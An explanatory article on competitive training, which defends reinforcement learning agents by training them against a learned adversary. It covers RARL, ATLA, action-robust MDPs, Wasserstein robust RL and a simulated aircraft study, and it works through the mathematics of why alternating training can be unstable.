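# Competitive training: defending reinforcement learning agents by training them against an adversary in their environment

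## What is competitive training, and how does it differ from adversarial training?

Competitive training is a defence for reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error. The developer trains the agent alongside a second learner, the adversary, which acts in the same environment and earns reward when the agent fails. Depending on the method, the adversary may push a simulated robot, override its motor commands, play against the agent in a game or tamper with messages between agents on a team. An agent trained this way should cope better after release, both with deliberate attackers and with unexpected conditions, such as a floor more slippery than the simulated one.

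Many papers call competitive training "adversarial training". Strictly, that name refers to a different method, developed in image recognition, which trains a model on inputs deliberately altered to cause errors. The two methods have a similar purpose and use much of the same mathematics, but they prepare an agent for different threats.

### Reinforcement learning and games

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024) illustrates several attacks with a self-driving car that changes lanes, and the same example can explain the basics. At each time step $t$, the state $s_t$ consists of the positions and speeds of all the vehicles. The car receives an observation of that state through its sensors, takes an action $a_t$, such as setting a steering angle, and collects a reward $r_t$, perhaps a small positive number for progress and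 a large negative one for a crash. The traffic then moves to a new state, partly by chance.

A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The notation $\pi(a \mid s)$ stands for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and in modern systems a neural network computes it. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

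The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash a hundred steps away counts a bit more than a third as much as a crash now. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return, $J(\pi)$. Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process when the agent observes the whole state, and a partially observable Markov decision process when it gets only a limited or noisy view.

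If a second learner drives a neighbouring car, the next state depends on what both drivers do, and each receives its own reward. This is a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. It is zero-sum if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Real traffic is not zero-sum, since other drivers mostly want to reach their own destinations. Designers of competitive training still make the reward zero-sum, because a neighbour rewarded for the first car's crashes will look for ways to cause them.

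Let $J(\pi, \nu)$ be the agent's expected return when it follows policy $\pi$ and the adversary follows policy $\nu$. A best response is a policy that does best against a fixed opponent, so the adversary's best response to a fixed agent is the $\nu$ that minimises $J(\pi, \nu)$. Ordinary reinforcement learning can search for this $\nu$, because a fixed agent is just part of the adversary's environment. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, possibly randomised, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with equal probability, which gives each an average score of 0.

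Exploitability measures how much worse an agent does against its worst-case opponent than at equilibrium. With $v^*$ for the agent's return at equilibrium, it is

$$v^* - \min_\nu J(\pi, \nu).$$

A player who always throws rock loses every round to paper, for a score of −1 and an exploitability of 1. If an adversary is trained against this player but training stops early, at a policy that throws paper half the time and rock otherwise, the rock player scores −0.5 and the measured exploitability is half the true value. Training an adversary always gives a lower bound on exploitability, so it can prove that an agent is weak, but failing to find a winning adversary proves little. In large games $v^*$ is also unknown, so papers usually report only the agent's return against the strongest adversary trained.

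In self-play, a learner trains against current or past copies of itself, which is how AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go. In competitive training, the adversary can have a different body and different abilities from the agent's. For example, a driving agent trained only through self-play may never meet a driver that brakes hard for no reason.

### How an attacker can reach an agent

*SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023) reviewed 57 papers and sorted attacks on trained agents by point of entry. It is the preprint of a survey that *ACM Computing Surveys* published in 2025.

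An attacker can alter the agent's observations. A patch on a road sign or a hacked sensor makes the car's network register something that is not there, while the traffic itself is unchanged. Most attacks in the survey are of this type. An attacker can also alter actions, so that the car picks a steering angle of $\alpha$ but the wheels turn by $\alpha + \epsilon$. If several cars coordinate by radio, someone may intercept and rewrite their messages, or join the network and send new ones. Standen and colleagues count these separately because a rewritten message still seems to come from a trusted source. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) selected which messages to alter, and in almost all of their test scenarios this did at least as much damage as picking messages at random.

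The remaining route requires no tampering. Another driver, using only the controls of its own car, can create a situation that the policy handles badly. The survey calls this "natural adversarial examples". *Defending against adversarial policies in reinforcement learning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the idea in a simulated contact game, where a runner wins by crossing a line behind a blocker and the blocker wins by preventing it. Blockers that trained against the runner learned odd behaviour that the rules allowed, such as throwing themselves on their backs or doing the splits.

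Standen and colleagues rate legal moves as the most feasible attack, because the attacker only needs to take part, but also as the hardest to find and the least effective. The feasibility rating is hard to dispute. The effectiveness rating is a judgement, since the survey doesn't compare the attack routes head to head and lists such a comparison as future research.

### What the agent trains against

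The survey separates the two defences by what the agent meets in training. In adversarial training the developer retrains the agent against the attack itself, mainly on perturbed observations. In competitive training the agent trains against an opponent that acts. Standen and colleagues list seven competitive defences:

| Defence | What the adversary does | Attack it counters | Effect on ordinary performance |
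|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | disturbs a simulated robot's movements | legal moves | positive |
| Probabilistic operator | replaces the agent's action with a set probability | altered actions | not evaluated |
| Noisy operator | adds a bounded change to the agent's action | altered actions | not evaluated |
| Adversary resistance | plays as the opponent in a two-player game | legal moves | not evaluated |
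| "Adversarial training" for power grids | acts against the grid's controller | legal moves | positive |
| ARTS | plays hostile members of a cooperative team | legal moves | negative |
| MACRL | alters messages between team members | altered messages | not evaluated |

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) is the best known of these. Its adversary disturbs the robot, which counts as a legal move only because the designers built a game that allows it.

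As the last column shows, nobody had measured how four of the seven defences affect the agent when no one is attacking. This matters because a driving agent that never changes lanes is very hard to trick into a bad lane change, and a paper that reports only results under attack could present it as a success. For the other three defences, ordinary performance rose twice and fell once, which is too little evidence for a general claim in either direction.

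Of the ten adversarial training defences the survey lists, nine counter altered observations and one counters altered messages. None of the competitive defences counters altered observations, so in practice the two categories differ mostly in which part of the system the adversary affects. Defences against altered messages are the exception, since they appear on both lists. For the method listed as MACRL, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to generate the most harmful messages, then framed attack and defence as a two-player zero-sum game, which is presumably why the survey classes the method as competitive.

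Later work uses the term more loosely. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps competitive training as a separate category that includes RARL, but describes it as a general game-theoretic framework and includes a wider range of work. In one of the methods it lists, the adversary is a model of the environment's physics rather than an opponent in the usual sense. This model shifts the dynamics to hurt the agent while staying within a fixed statistical distance of the original. Another method trains a power grid's voltage controller against an attacker with the opposite reward. A third trains a swarm of robots against a learned disturber and later against a pool of stored disturbers.

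All of those fit the idea of a learner that profits from the agent's failure, but the entry on virtual power plants does not. In it, an operator and several small local grids bargain over electricity prices, each maximising its own payoff. Nobody in this game gains from making another party fail, so it is a stretch to call it a defence against attack. Wu and colleagues also classify the two action-altering methods from the table above as "robust learning", even though both train the agent against an adversary. The two surveys agree on how to classify RARL, but on little else.

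### The two objectives

The difference is easier to pin down in the mathematics. Let $Q(s, a)$ be the return that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. One common form of adversarial training then solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_s \Big[ \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} Q\big(s, \pi(s + \delta)\big) \Big].$$

For each state, the inner minimum is over changes $\delta$ to a single input. The bound $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small, often too small for a person to notice. The policy picks an action based on the altered input, and $Q$ gives the value of that action in the true state. Some versions instead use the $\delta$ that changes the policy's output the most, regardless of how much it lowers the agent's return.

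Competitive training solves

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_t \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t, b_t) \Big], \qquad s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, b_t).$$

Here $b_t$ is the adversary's action, drawn from its policy $\nu$, and $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state. The inner minimum is over whole policies. Since $T$ depends on the adversary's action, that action affects the agent's next state and every state after it.

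As Schott and colleagues point out, an altered observation affects the rest of an episode only if it changes the agent's decision. If the car misreads a sign but steers the same way, the attack has no effect. A change to the dynamics, by contrast, alters the next state whatever the agent decides. It can also be gradual, as when a hostile driver alongside slows down over ten seconds until the car is boxed in behind a lorry as its exit approaches. No single moment of this looks like an attack, and a search over one input at a time cannot find it.

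Searching for $\nu$ also takes far more computation than searching for $\delta$. A developer with access to the network's internals can find a crude $\delta$ with a single gradient calculation, but finding a good $\nu$ is a reinforcement learning problem in its own right, which requires running its own episodes and can fail in its own ways. Adversarial training limits the adversary by a distance, $\varepsilon$, while in competitive training somebody has to decide what the adversary can do, such as how hard it may push or which car it drives.

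Both formulas only approximate what happens in training. The second assumes that the agent faces the worst possible adversary at every stage. In practice, it faces the current adversary, which is only partly trained and may be stuck on one strategy. Developers usually alternate, updating one side while holding the other fixed, and hope that the pair ends up near the solution.

### ATLA, a border case

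Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, is the hardest method to classify as either competitive or adversarial training. Its adversary is itself a reinforcement learner, but it can only corrupt what the agent observes.

At each step, the adversary receives the true state and proposes a change to it. The program clips the change to the permitted size and passes the corrupted state to the agent, which chooses an action based on it. The simulator then applies that action to the true state, not the corrupted one. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. The researchers alternate between updating the agent with the adversary frozen and updating the adversary with the agent frozen.

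One reason to use a learned adversary is that a policy can have flaws that don't come from a fragile neural network. Zhang and colleagues show this in a small grid world where an agent walks to a target past several traps. The agent's policy is a lookup table, so there is no network to fool, and without interference it reaches the target every time. But an adversary allowed to misreport the agent's position by one cell learned to send it into a trap repeatedly.

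The same example shows how ATLA differs from RARL. When the adversary's policy is fixed, a RARL agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, because the adversary is then part of the environment, whereas an ATLA agent faces a partially observable one, because it can't reliably observe its own position. The partially observable problem is harder, and solving it generally requires memory. In the grid world, a controller with eight internal memory states cancelled almost all of the adversary's effect.

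For larger tasks, the researchers gave the agent a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. They tested it on simulated walking bodies, two of which appear below. Each attacked score is the agent's lowest under six types of attack, including attacks by new adversaries trained against the finished agent. For each method, the researchers trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

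| Training method | HalfCheetah, no attack | HalfCheetah, attacked | Ant, no attack | Ant, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 7117 | −660 | 5687 | −872 |
| Smoothness penalty only | 3632 | 3028 | 4292 | 2511 |
| ATLA with memory | 5766 | 2485 | 5612 | 716 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 6157 | 4806 | 5359 | 3765 |

The smoothness penalty, an older defence in the spirit of adversarial training, discourages the network from changing its output when its input changes slightly. A negative score means that the attack made the body move backwards. On Ant, whose state consists of 111 numbers, the learned adversary alone helped far less than the penalty alone. Combining the two gave the best results under attack on all four bodies in the study. This is decent evidence that the two methods repair different faults, with the penalty acting on the fragile network and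 the adversary on the flawed policy. However, the individual scores are noisier than they appear in the table. For example, the attacked HalfCheetah score for ATLA with memory had a standard deviation of 1488 across episodes.

In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) raised the concern that an agent defended by training against one adversary may simply adapt to that type of attacker. They kept ATLA's alternating scheme but used a different learned attacker. ATLA outperformed the new version against the attacker ATLA had trained with, but the new version outperformed ATLA by a much larger margin against the new attacker. The choice of training attacker therefore mattered, and the new one was the better choice overall.

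Standen and colleagues classify this successor as adversarial training, though by their definition it could also count as competitive training, since the agent trains against a second learner with a long-term goal. Their classification makes sense if the adversary in competitive training must act in the environment, not only on the agent's view of it. But that test is hard to apply to the message-altering defence they list as competitive, because a message from a teammate is also something the agent observes. They acknowledge this overlap.

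The names used in papers are little help in identifying the method. Schott and colleagues use "adversarial training" for every method in which an agent trains against an attacker, whether the attacker alters observations, actions or traffic. The power-grid defence in the first table is called adversarial training in the paper that presents it, but a survey lists it as competitive. "Robust reinforcement learning" is also ambiguous, since some authors use it for robustness to corrupted observations and others for robustness to changes in the environment's dynamics. To know which method a paper tested, readers have to check what the adversary could change and whether it was also learning.

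## How does an agent train against an adversary that disturbs its movements?

RARL, in which an adversary disturbs a simulated robot, is built on an idea from control engineering, that errors in a simulator act like extra forces on the robot. If the simulator has the floor's friction slightly wrong, the real robot moves as if something were pushing it, so an agent that can cope with the push can also cope with the wrong friction. Engineers rarely know which errors a simulator contains, but they can still prepare an agent for forces, especially the most harmful ones.

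### Modelling errors as hostile forces

H-infinity control, a branch of control theory, makes this idea precise. Let $w(t)$ be the disturbance acting on a machine at time $t$, and let $z(t)$ be the error that the engineer wants to keep small, such as the angle between a balanced pole and the vertical. For a machine that starts with no error, the controller has to guarantee

$$\int_0^\infty z(t)^2\,dt \;\le\; \kappa^2 \int_0^\infty w(t)^2\,dt$$

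for every possible disturbance. The constant $\kappa$ limits how much the system can amplify a disturbance.

This guarantee covers modelling errors because they form a loop with the machine. A deviation from the target produces a disturbance through the model's error, and the disturbance causes more deviation. If $\kappa$ is 2 and the modelling error turns any deviation into a disturbance less than half its size, each trip around the loop shrinks the deviation and the system stays stable. Control theorists call this result the small gain theorem.

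An engineer can find such a controller by solving a game. One player chooses the controls to minimise the integral of $z^2 - \kappa^2 w^2$, and the other chooses the disturbance to maximise it. Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, brought this game into reinforcement learning, first in a conference paper in 2000 and then in a journal article in 2005. In their version, the two learners compete over

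$$q(t) = r(t) + \kappa^2 w(t)^2,$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward. The agent tries to raise $q$ and the adversary tries to lower it, so every push costs the adversary something, and a harder push costs more. A smaller $\kappa$ makes pushing cheaper, and if $\kappa$ is too small the game has no usable solution.

In one form of the method, the agent, the adversary and a critic learn together. The critic predicts the return, while the agent and the adversary each try small random changes to their actions. The agent shifts towards changes that lead to a higher return than the critic predicted, and the adversary shifts towards changes that lead to a lower one.

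Morimoto and Doya tested the approach on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to swing up and hold upright. In training, the pendulum weighed 1 kg and had a friction coefficient of 0.01. They then raised the weight to 3 kg and the friction to 0.3. Their equation of motion shows how this change acts as a force. With $\theta$ for the angle from upright and $T$ for the motor's torque, the original and the altered pendulum (both 1 m long) obey

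$$\ddot\theta = 9.8\sin\theta - 0.01\,\dot\theta + T \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ddot\theta = 9.8\sin\theta - 0.10\,\dot\theta + \tfrac{1}{3}T.$$

The difference between them is $-0.09\,\dot\theta - \tfrac{2}{3}T$. In effect, the heavier pendulum is the original one plus an opponent that cancels two-thirds of every torque and adds some drag. Random noise is a poor substitute for this opponent because it helps the motor about as often as it hinders it. Morimoto and Doya argued more generally that the disturbance caused by a modelling error can be strongly correlated over time, so treating it as ordinary noise may be wrong.

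An agent from standard training and one trained with an adversary both succeeded on the original pendulum, and the standard agent needed fewer swings. Only the agent trained with an adversary succeeded on the altered pendulum. With one task and one altered pendulum, the experiment shows that the idea can work but not how widely it applies. The researchers also ran a simplified linear version of the task, for which control theory gives an exact solution. The learned estimate of the return converged to the exact one, and the learned policies came close to the exact ones.

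### How RARL trains the two learners

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks and simulated robots with legs. For example, they wanted a robot that learned to walk on carpet to also be able to walk on ice.

One way to get there is domain randomisation, which trains the agent under randomly varied physical parameters, such as mass and friction, with no adversary. Pinto and colleagues objected that nobody can list every way in which a simulator might differ from reality. Forces can stand in for many of these differences at once, but there are too many possible forces to try them all. RARL therefore has a second learner search for the harmful ones. The procedure is as follows:

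1. Both policies start with random parameters.
2. The adversary's policy stays frozen while the two learners play a batch of episodes. At each time step both observe the state, the agent sets the torques at its joints and the adversary chooses its forces. The simulator computes the next state from both actions and gives the agent a reward $r_t$.
3. An optimiser adjusts the agent's policy to raise its return. Steps 2 and 3 repeat a set number of times.
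4. The agent's policy stays frozen while the adversary trains in the same way, with $-r_t$ as its reward.
5. The program goes back to step 2.

Because one side is always frozen, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can update the other. Pinto and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far a single update can change a policy. Both policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The researchers kept updating the adversary during training because an agent facing a fixed adversary could have learned to counter only that adversary's particular disturbances.

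Ideally, training ends at a Nash equilibrium between the two policies. The computation needed to find one directly grows exponentially with the number of available actions. Alternating updates need far less computation but may not converge.

The developer also decides what the adversary can do. The simplest choice is to give it the same controls as the agent, which Pinto and colleagues compare to a driving student and an instructor fighting for control of a dual-control car. But the adversary exists only in simulation, so it can also have powers that the agent lacks. For example, a developer who knows a robot's weak points can let the adversary apply forces to them.

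The maximum force determines how harsh the training is. At zero, RARL is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, while an adversary with unlimited force could prevent the agent from ever succeeding. Pinto and colleagues relate the settings in between to conditional value at risk, a measure that averages only the worst outcomes. Let $\rho$ be the agent's return in a randomly drawn version of the environment, and let $Q_\alpha(\rho)$ be the value that $\rho$ stays at or below with probability $\alpha$. The quantity to maximise is

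$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho \;\big|\; \rho \le Q_\alpha(\rho)\big].$$

EPOpt, an earlier method, trains an agent to maximise its average return in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of environments. With 100 environments and $\alpha = 0.1$, these are the ten worst. EPOpt draws many environments with different masses and frictions and trains on those where the agent did worst. RARL instead trains an adversary to cause bad episodes. A stronger adversary corresponds loosely to a smaller $\alpha$, but Pinto and colleagues give no formula for converting a force into a percentile, and the adversary's episodes don't come from a distribution of environments that a developer chose.

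### What the RARL experiments found

The experiments used five standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. HalfCheetah and Walker2d are two-legged bodies that have to run or walk forward, Hopper has one leg, Swimmer moves through a viscous fluid, and InvertedPendulum is a pole balanced on a cart. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points and compared RARL with TRPO alone. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the return for each method's best policy, with no adversary present.

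| Task | Where the adversary pushes in training | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

RARL's best policy was about 7% better than the baseline on HalfCheetah and 8% better on Walker2d, but about 1% worse on Swimmer and Hopper. According to the paper's abstract, RARL outperforms the baseline even without an adversary, but for the best policies this is true on only two of the five tasks.

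Across all 50 policies, however, RARL had the higher mean on all four of the harder tasks, and its results on Hopper also varied much less from run to run. The two findings fit together if RARL mainly prevents bad training runs. It then gives a developer who can train only one hopper a better chance of getting a good one, but in ordinary conditions it doesn't help a developer who can train 50 and keep the best.

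The researchers next froze each finished agent and trained a new adversary against it. This test comes closest to measuring exploitability, and the RARL agents did better on it than those trained with TRPO alone. However, RARL had an advantage because the new adversaries were similar to the ones its agents had trained against, and later experiments on agents trained with a single adversary were less encouraging.

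The tests with changed mass and friction address the original idea more directly, because both had stayed at their standard values throughout training. RARL agents earned higher returns than the baseline agents when the robot's torso was made lighter or heavier, and also when the floor's friction changed. When Pinto and colleagues varied both at once on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL earned higher returns for most combinations. Training against forces therefore helped agents handle physical changes they had never met, at least in these simulations.

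The adversary learned to push the pole further over when it was tilted and the cart was standing still. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay under the pole and risked running off the end of its track. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have recovered by slowing down. On Hopper, the adversary held the robot back in the air and reduced its grip on the ground. These tactics depend on timing, so random pushes would rarely reproduce them.

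The RARL experiments compared it only with TRPO, which isn't designed to be robust. In *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019) complained that papers in this area seldom compare their methods with other robust ones, and that beating an ordinary algorithm is easy. The most informative comparison would have been with agents trained under random disturbances of the same size. Without it, the experiments don't show how much of the benefit came from using an adversary that learns and how much came from training under disturbances of any kind.

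### Taking over the agent's actions

RARL needs a simulator in which the developer can apply forces to chosen points on a body. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two games in which the adversary interferes with the agent's actions instead, the probabilistic and noisy operators in the earlier list of competitive defences. One number, $\alpha$, sets the adversary's strength in both games, and the developer doesn't have to specify a range of masses or frictions.

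In the probabilistic action robust Markov decision process (PR-MDP), the adversary takes over completely at random moments. At each step, the environment executes the agent's action with probability $1-\alpha$ and the adversary's with probability $\alpha$. With $\pi$ for the agent and $\nu$ for the adversary, as before, the combined policy is

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\nu(a \mid s).$$

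In the noisy action robust version (NR-MDP), the adversary interferes a little at every step. The agent picks $a$, the adversary's policy picks $b$ to lower the agent's return, and the environment executes the blend $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha b$. Tessler and colleagues compare the PR-MDP to a sudden shove and the NR-MDP to a constant force, such as extra weight. Wu and colleagues describe the NR-MDP as a model of Gaussian noise, which leaves out the adversary.

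An illustrative example shows how the PR-MDP changes what an agent prefers. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a short path that pays 10 or a long path that pays 8. The short path has four steps along a ledge and the long path has one. If the adversary takes over on a ledge step, it walks the robot off the edge and the episode is worth 0. Ignoring discounting, the expected returns are

$$V_{\text{short}} = 10(1-\alpha)^4, \qquad V_{\text{long}} = 8(1-\alpha).$$

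With no adversary, the short path is worth 10 and the long path 8. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the short path is worth 6.56 and the long path 7.2, so the agent learns to take the long path. The two are equal when $(1-\alpha)^3 = 0.8$, or $\alpha \approx 0.072$.

Random takeovers would have a weaker effect. If a random action on the ledge led to a fall only one time in four, then at $\alpha = 0.1$ the chance of falling would be 2.5% per exposed step. The short path along the ledge would be worth about 9.04 and the long one 7.8, so the agent would still choose the ledge. Training for robustness can also reduce the agent's reward. An agent that trained against the adversary at $\alpha = 0.1$ and then works where nothing goes wrong collects 8 instead of 10.

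The two games differ in whether the agent needs to randomise. In the PR-MDP, a deterministic policy is enough, because either the agent's action or the adversary's takes effect at each step, never both, so the agent's best choice doesn't depend on what the adversary would do in that same step.

The NR-MDP combines the agent's and adversary's actions, so the adversary can exploit a predictable agent. In another invented example, actions range from −1 to 1, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the reward is the absolute value of the executed action. If the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1, the two cancel and the reward is 0. The adversary can cancel any other fixed action in the same way. If the agent instead plays 1 or −1 with equal probability, its average reward is 0.5 whatever the adversary does.

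For the PR-MDP, Tessler and colleagues proved that a procedure much like RARL's reaches the equilibrium. In each round, the agent finds its best response to the current adversary, and then the adversary's policy moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards a more harmful one. Each round multiplies the worst remaining error in the estimated return by at most $1 - \eta + \gamma\eta$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 1$, the error shrinks by at least 1% per round. The proof assumes a finite number of states and exact calculation. Neither assumption holds with neural networks, and Tessler and colleagues describe their practical algorithm as a heuristic.

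That algorithm modifies deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard method for continuous actions. The researchers chose its settings on Hopper, where the PR-MDP worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. The NR-MDP often did well too, but small changes in its settings could alter the results drastically. The researchers then used $\alpha = 0.1$ for both games on other MuJoCo tasks. On most of them, both versions beat plain DDPG when the body's mass changed or when random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own. On InvertedPendulum, however, the PR-MDP did worse than standard training, possibly because an adversary that strong makes balancing the pole impossible.

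Both versions also beat DDPG on most tasks without any disturbance. The paper therefore did measure the effect on ordinary performance, although the survey by Standen and colleagues lists it as "not evaluated" for these two methods.

That result seems to conflict with the path example, in which robustness reduces performance. This is probably because DDPG doesn't find the best policy in the first place, so anything that improves learning can raise performance more than caution lowers it. To find the source of the gain, Tessler and colleagues let the agent act alone while collecting experience but still updated its policy as if the adversary could interfere. Most of the improvement remained in the NR-MDP, so it came mainly from the changed training objective. In the PR-MDP, the improvement depended on the adversary actually taking over during training. The takeovers also pushed the agent into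 situations it wouldn't have explored by itself, and the PR-MDP agent beat the baseline even without the random exploration that DDPG normally needs.

These experiments test robustness to untargeted changes more than robustness to attackers. They change masses or replace actions with random ones, whereas a new adversary would choose its actions to exploit a particular agent's weaknesses.

### Letting the adversary choose the physics

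If the worry is that the simulator has the wrong mass or friction, the adversary could change those directly. This is how Wasserstein robust reinforcement learning works, the method from Wu and colleagues' list in which the adversary is a model of the environment's physics. Abdullah and colleagues give the adversary control of a vector $\phi$ of physical parameters, such as the density of each body part, the damping of the joints and the friction of the ground. The objective is

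$$\max_\pi \min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\phi}[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[W_2^2\big(P_\phi(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P_0(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $P_0$ gives the probabilities of the next state in the original simulator, $P_\phi$ gives them in the altered one, and $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Under the limit $\varepsilon$, the adversary can therefore make the physics slightly wrong all the time or very wrong occasionally, but not very wrong all the time. Abdullah and colleagues argue that this matches what people expect of a reasonable model.

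Training again alternates between the adversary and the agent. The program first freezes the agent and searches for the most harmful $\phi$ within the limit. It treats the simulator as a black box, trying small random changes to the parameters to find which lower the return. The agent then trains in the resulting world. The researchers initially used a neural network to generate the altered physics, but it produced impossible worlds, such as one in which a pole's angle changed while its angular velocity stayed at zero. Changing the simulator's real parameters instead ensures that every altered world obeys the laws of mechanics.

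Unlike RARL's adversary, this one sets the physics for a whole episode and can't respond to what the agent does, so it can't wait until the robot is off balance.

Abdullah and colleagues varied the length of the balanced pole and the density of the Hopper's and Walker's torsos. Their method kept higher returns than ordinary training, RARL and the PR-MDP, but with some loss of best-case return on Hopper and Walker. They also built 1000 versions of Hopper with all 11 physical parameters changed. An agent whose adversary had controlled only friction and torso density had returns clustered around 3000, while most returns for an agent from standard training were around 1000.

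The comparison with RARL favours the new method, because the tests varied the same kind of parameters that the new method's adversary had controlled in training. But RARL was meant to let forces stand in for such parameters. The result suggests that they do so imperfectly, and that a developer who knows which parameters are uncertain should let the adversary control those. Abdullah and colleagues did not compare their method with random sampling, which they acknowledge might work just as well for a few parameters. They expected their search to be more efficient when many parameters vary, but they couldn't test it against EPOpt because they found no code for it.

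### A simulated aircraft

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) compared an adversary with random disturbances, which the earlier RARL experiments had not done. They used RARL to train a controller for a detailed simulation of a small uncrewed aircraft weighing 4.9 kg, with a wingspan of 2.1 m. The aircraft has to follow figure-of-eight paths in winds of 3 to 7 m/s with added gusts, noisy sensors and a short delay in its controls.

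The agent adjusts the elevator, ailerons, rudder and throttle 25 times a second. The adversary alters six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and turning moments on the aircraft. The limits on how large these changes can be and how fast they can grow come from flight data. The agent earns reward for staying close to the path and loses some for abrupt commands or for pushing the controls to their limits. The adversary receives the negative of the agent's reward.

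For comparison, the researchers trained other agents under random changes to the same coefficients, with the same limits on size and speed. They trained four policies for each method and training length and flew each policy 1000 times. An adversary disturbed these flights. It had trained against a separate, conventionally designed controller, so it wasn't tailored to any of the agents. The table gives averages over the four policies.

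| Training | Iterations | Mean distance from path | Largest distance from path | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m | 6.67 |
| Random changes | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m | 5.16 |
| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m | 5.56 |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m | 5.01 |

The agents trained with an adversary performed best after 500 iterations, although they had been the worst of all after 100, probably because they had not yet learned to fly well while also facing an opponent. Compared with 500 iterations of random changes, training with the adversary reduced the mean error by 15% and the largest error by 27%. One would expect a larger effect on the largest error, since the adversary seeks out the agent's worst moments. In the worst flights, agents trained with the adversary for 500 iterations rarely strayed more than 15 m from the path, while the other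 agents sometimes strayed as far as 25 m.

Each group had only four policies, but after 500 iterations even the least accurate policy trained with an adversary had a lower mean error (4.45 m) than the most accurate one trained on random changes (4.51 m). Training with an adversary uses more simulation per iteration, because the adversary needs its own episodes. The extra simulation probably doesn't explain the gap, since the agents trained on random changes became slightly less accurate between 100 and 500 iterations. This result is better evidence for a learning adversary than anything in the original RARL paper, although it comes from a single aircraft model.

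Marquis and colleagues then trained one agent for 1000 iterations and compared it with the conventional controller. Under adversarial disturbances, the agent's mean error was 2.77 m versus 5.96 m for the conventional controller, and its largest error averaged 8.02 m versus 12.12 m. Under random disturbances, the mean errors were 2.29 m and 4.98 m. Both controllers did worse against the adversary, so it had learned disturbances more harmful than random ones. In a sample flight, the adversary mostly kept the coefficients at their limits, but began to switch some of them back and forth as the aircraft came out of a turn.

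Nobody trained a new adversary against the finished agents, so it remains unknown how exploitable they are. The results also come entirely from simulation, though Marquis and colleagues plan flight tests. They warn that a different reward or tuning could have changed the outcome.

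## Why is the training unstable, and how strong should the adversary be?

RARL updates the agent and its adversary in turns and relies on the pair settling near an equilibrium. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the environment stays the same while the agent improves, each improvement by one learner changes the problem for the other. Both can therefore make progress at every step and still never settle.

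### Two learners that chase each other

A game with two numbers is enough to show the problem. Suppose $x$ is how far a robot leans to the right and $y$ is how hard the adversary pushes from the right, with negative values for the left. The robot's score is

$$f(x, y) = xy,$$

so the robot gains by leaning into the push, and the adversary gains by pushing from the other side. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$.

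Suppose the two start somewhere else and take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time:

$$x' = x + 0.1y, \qquad y' = y - 0.1x.$$

Then $x'^2 + y'^2 = 1.01\,(x^2 + y^2)$, so each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005. After 1000 steps the pair is about 145 times as far from equilibrium as it was at the start, even though each side always moved in the direction that improved its own score.

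If the agent and adversary take turns instead, so that the adversary responds to $x'$ rather than $x$, the quantity $x^2 + y^2 + 0.1xy$ stays constant. The pair circles an ellipse about once every 63 steps without converging. RARL also takes turns, but it gives each side many updates per turn. In this game, taking more than 20 steps per turn makes the pair spiral outwards again, and at 30 steps their distance from the origin grows nearly sevenfold per round.

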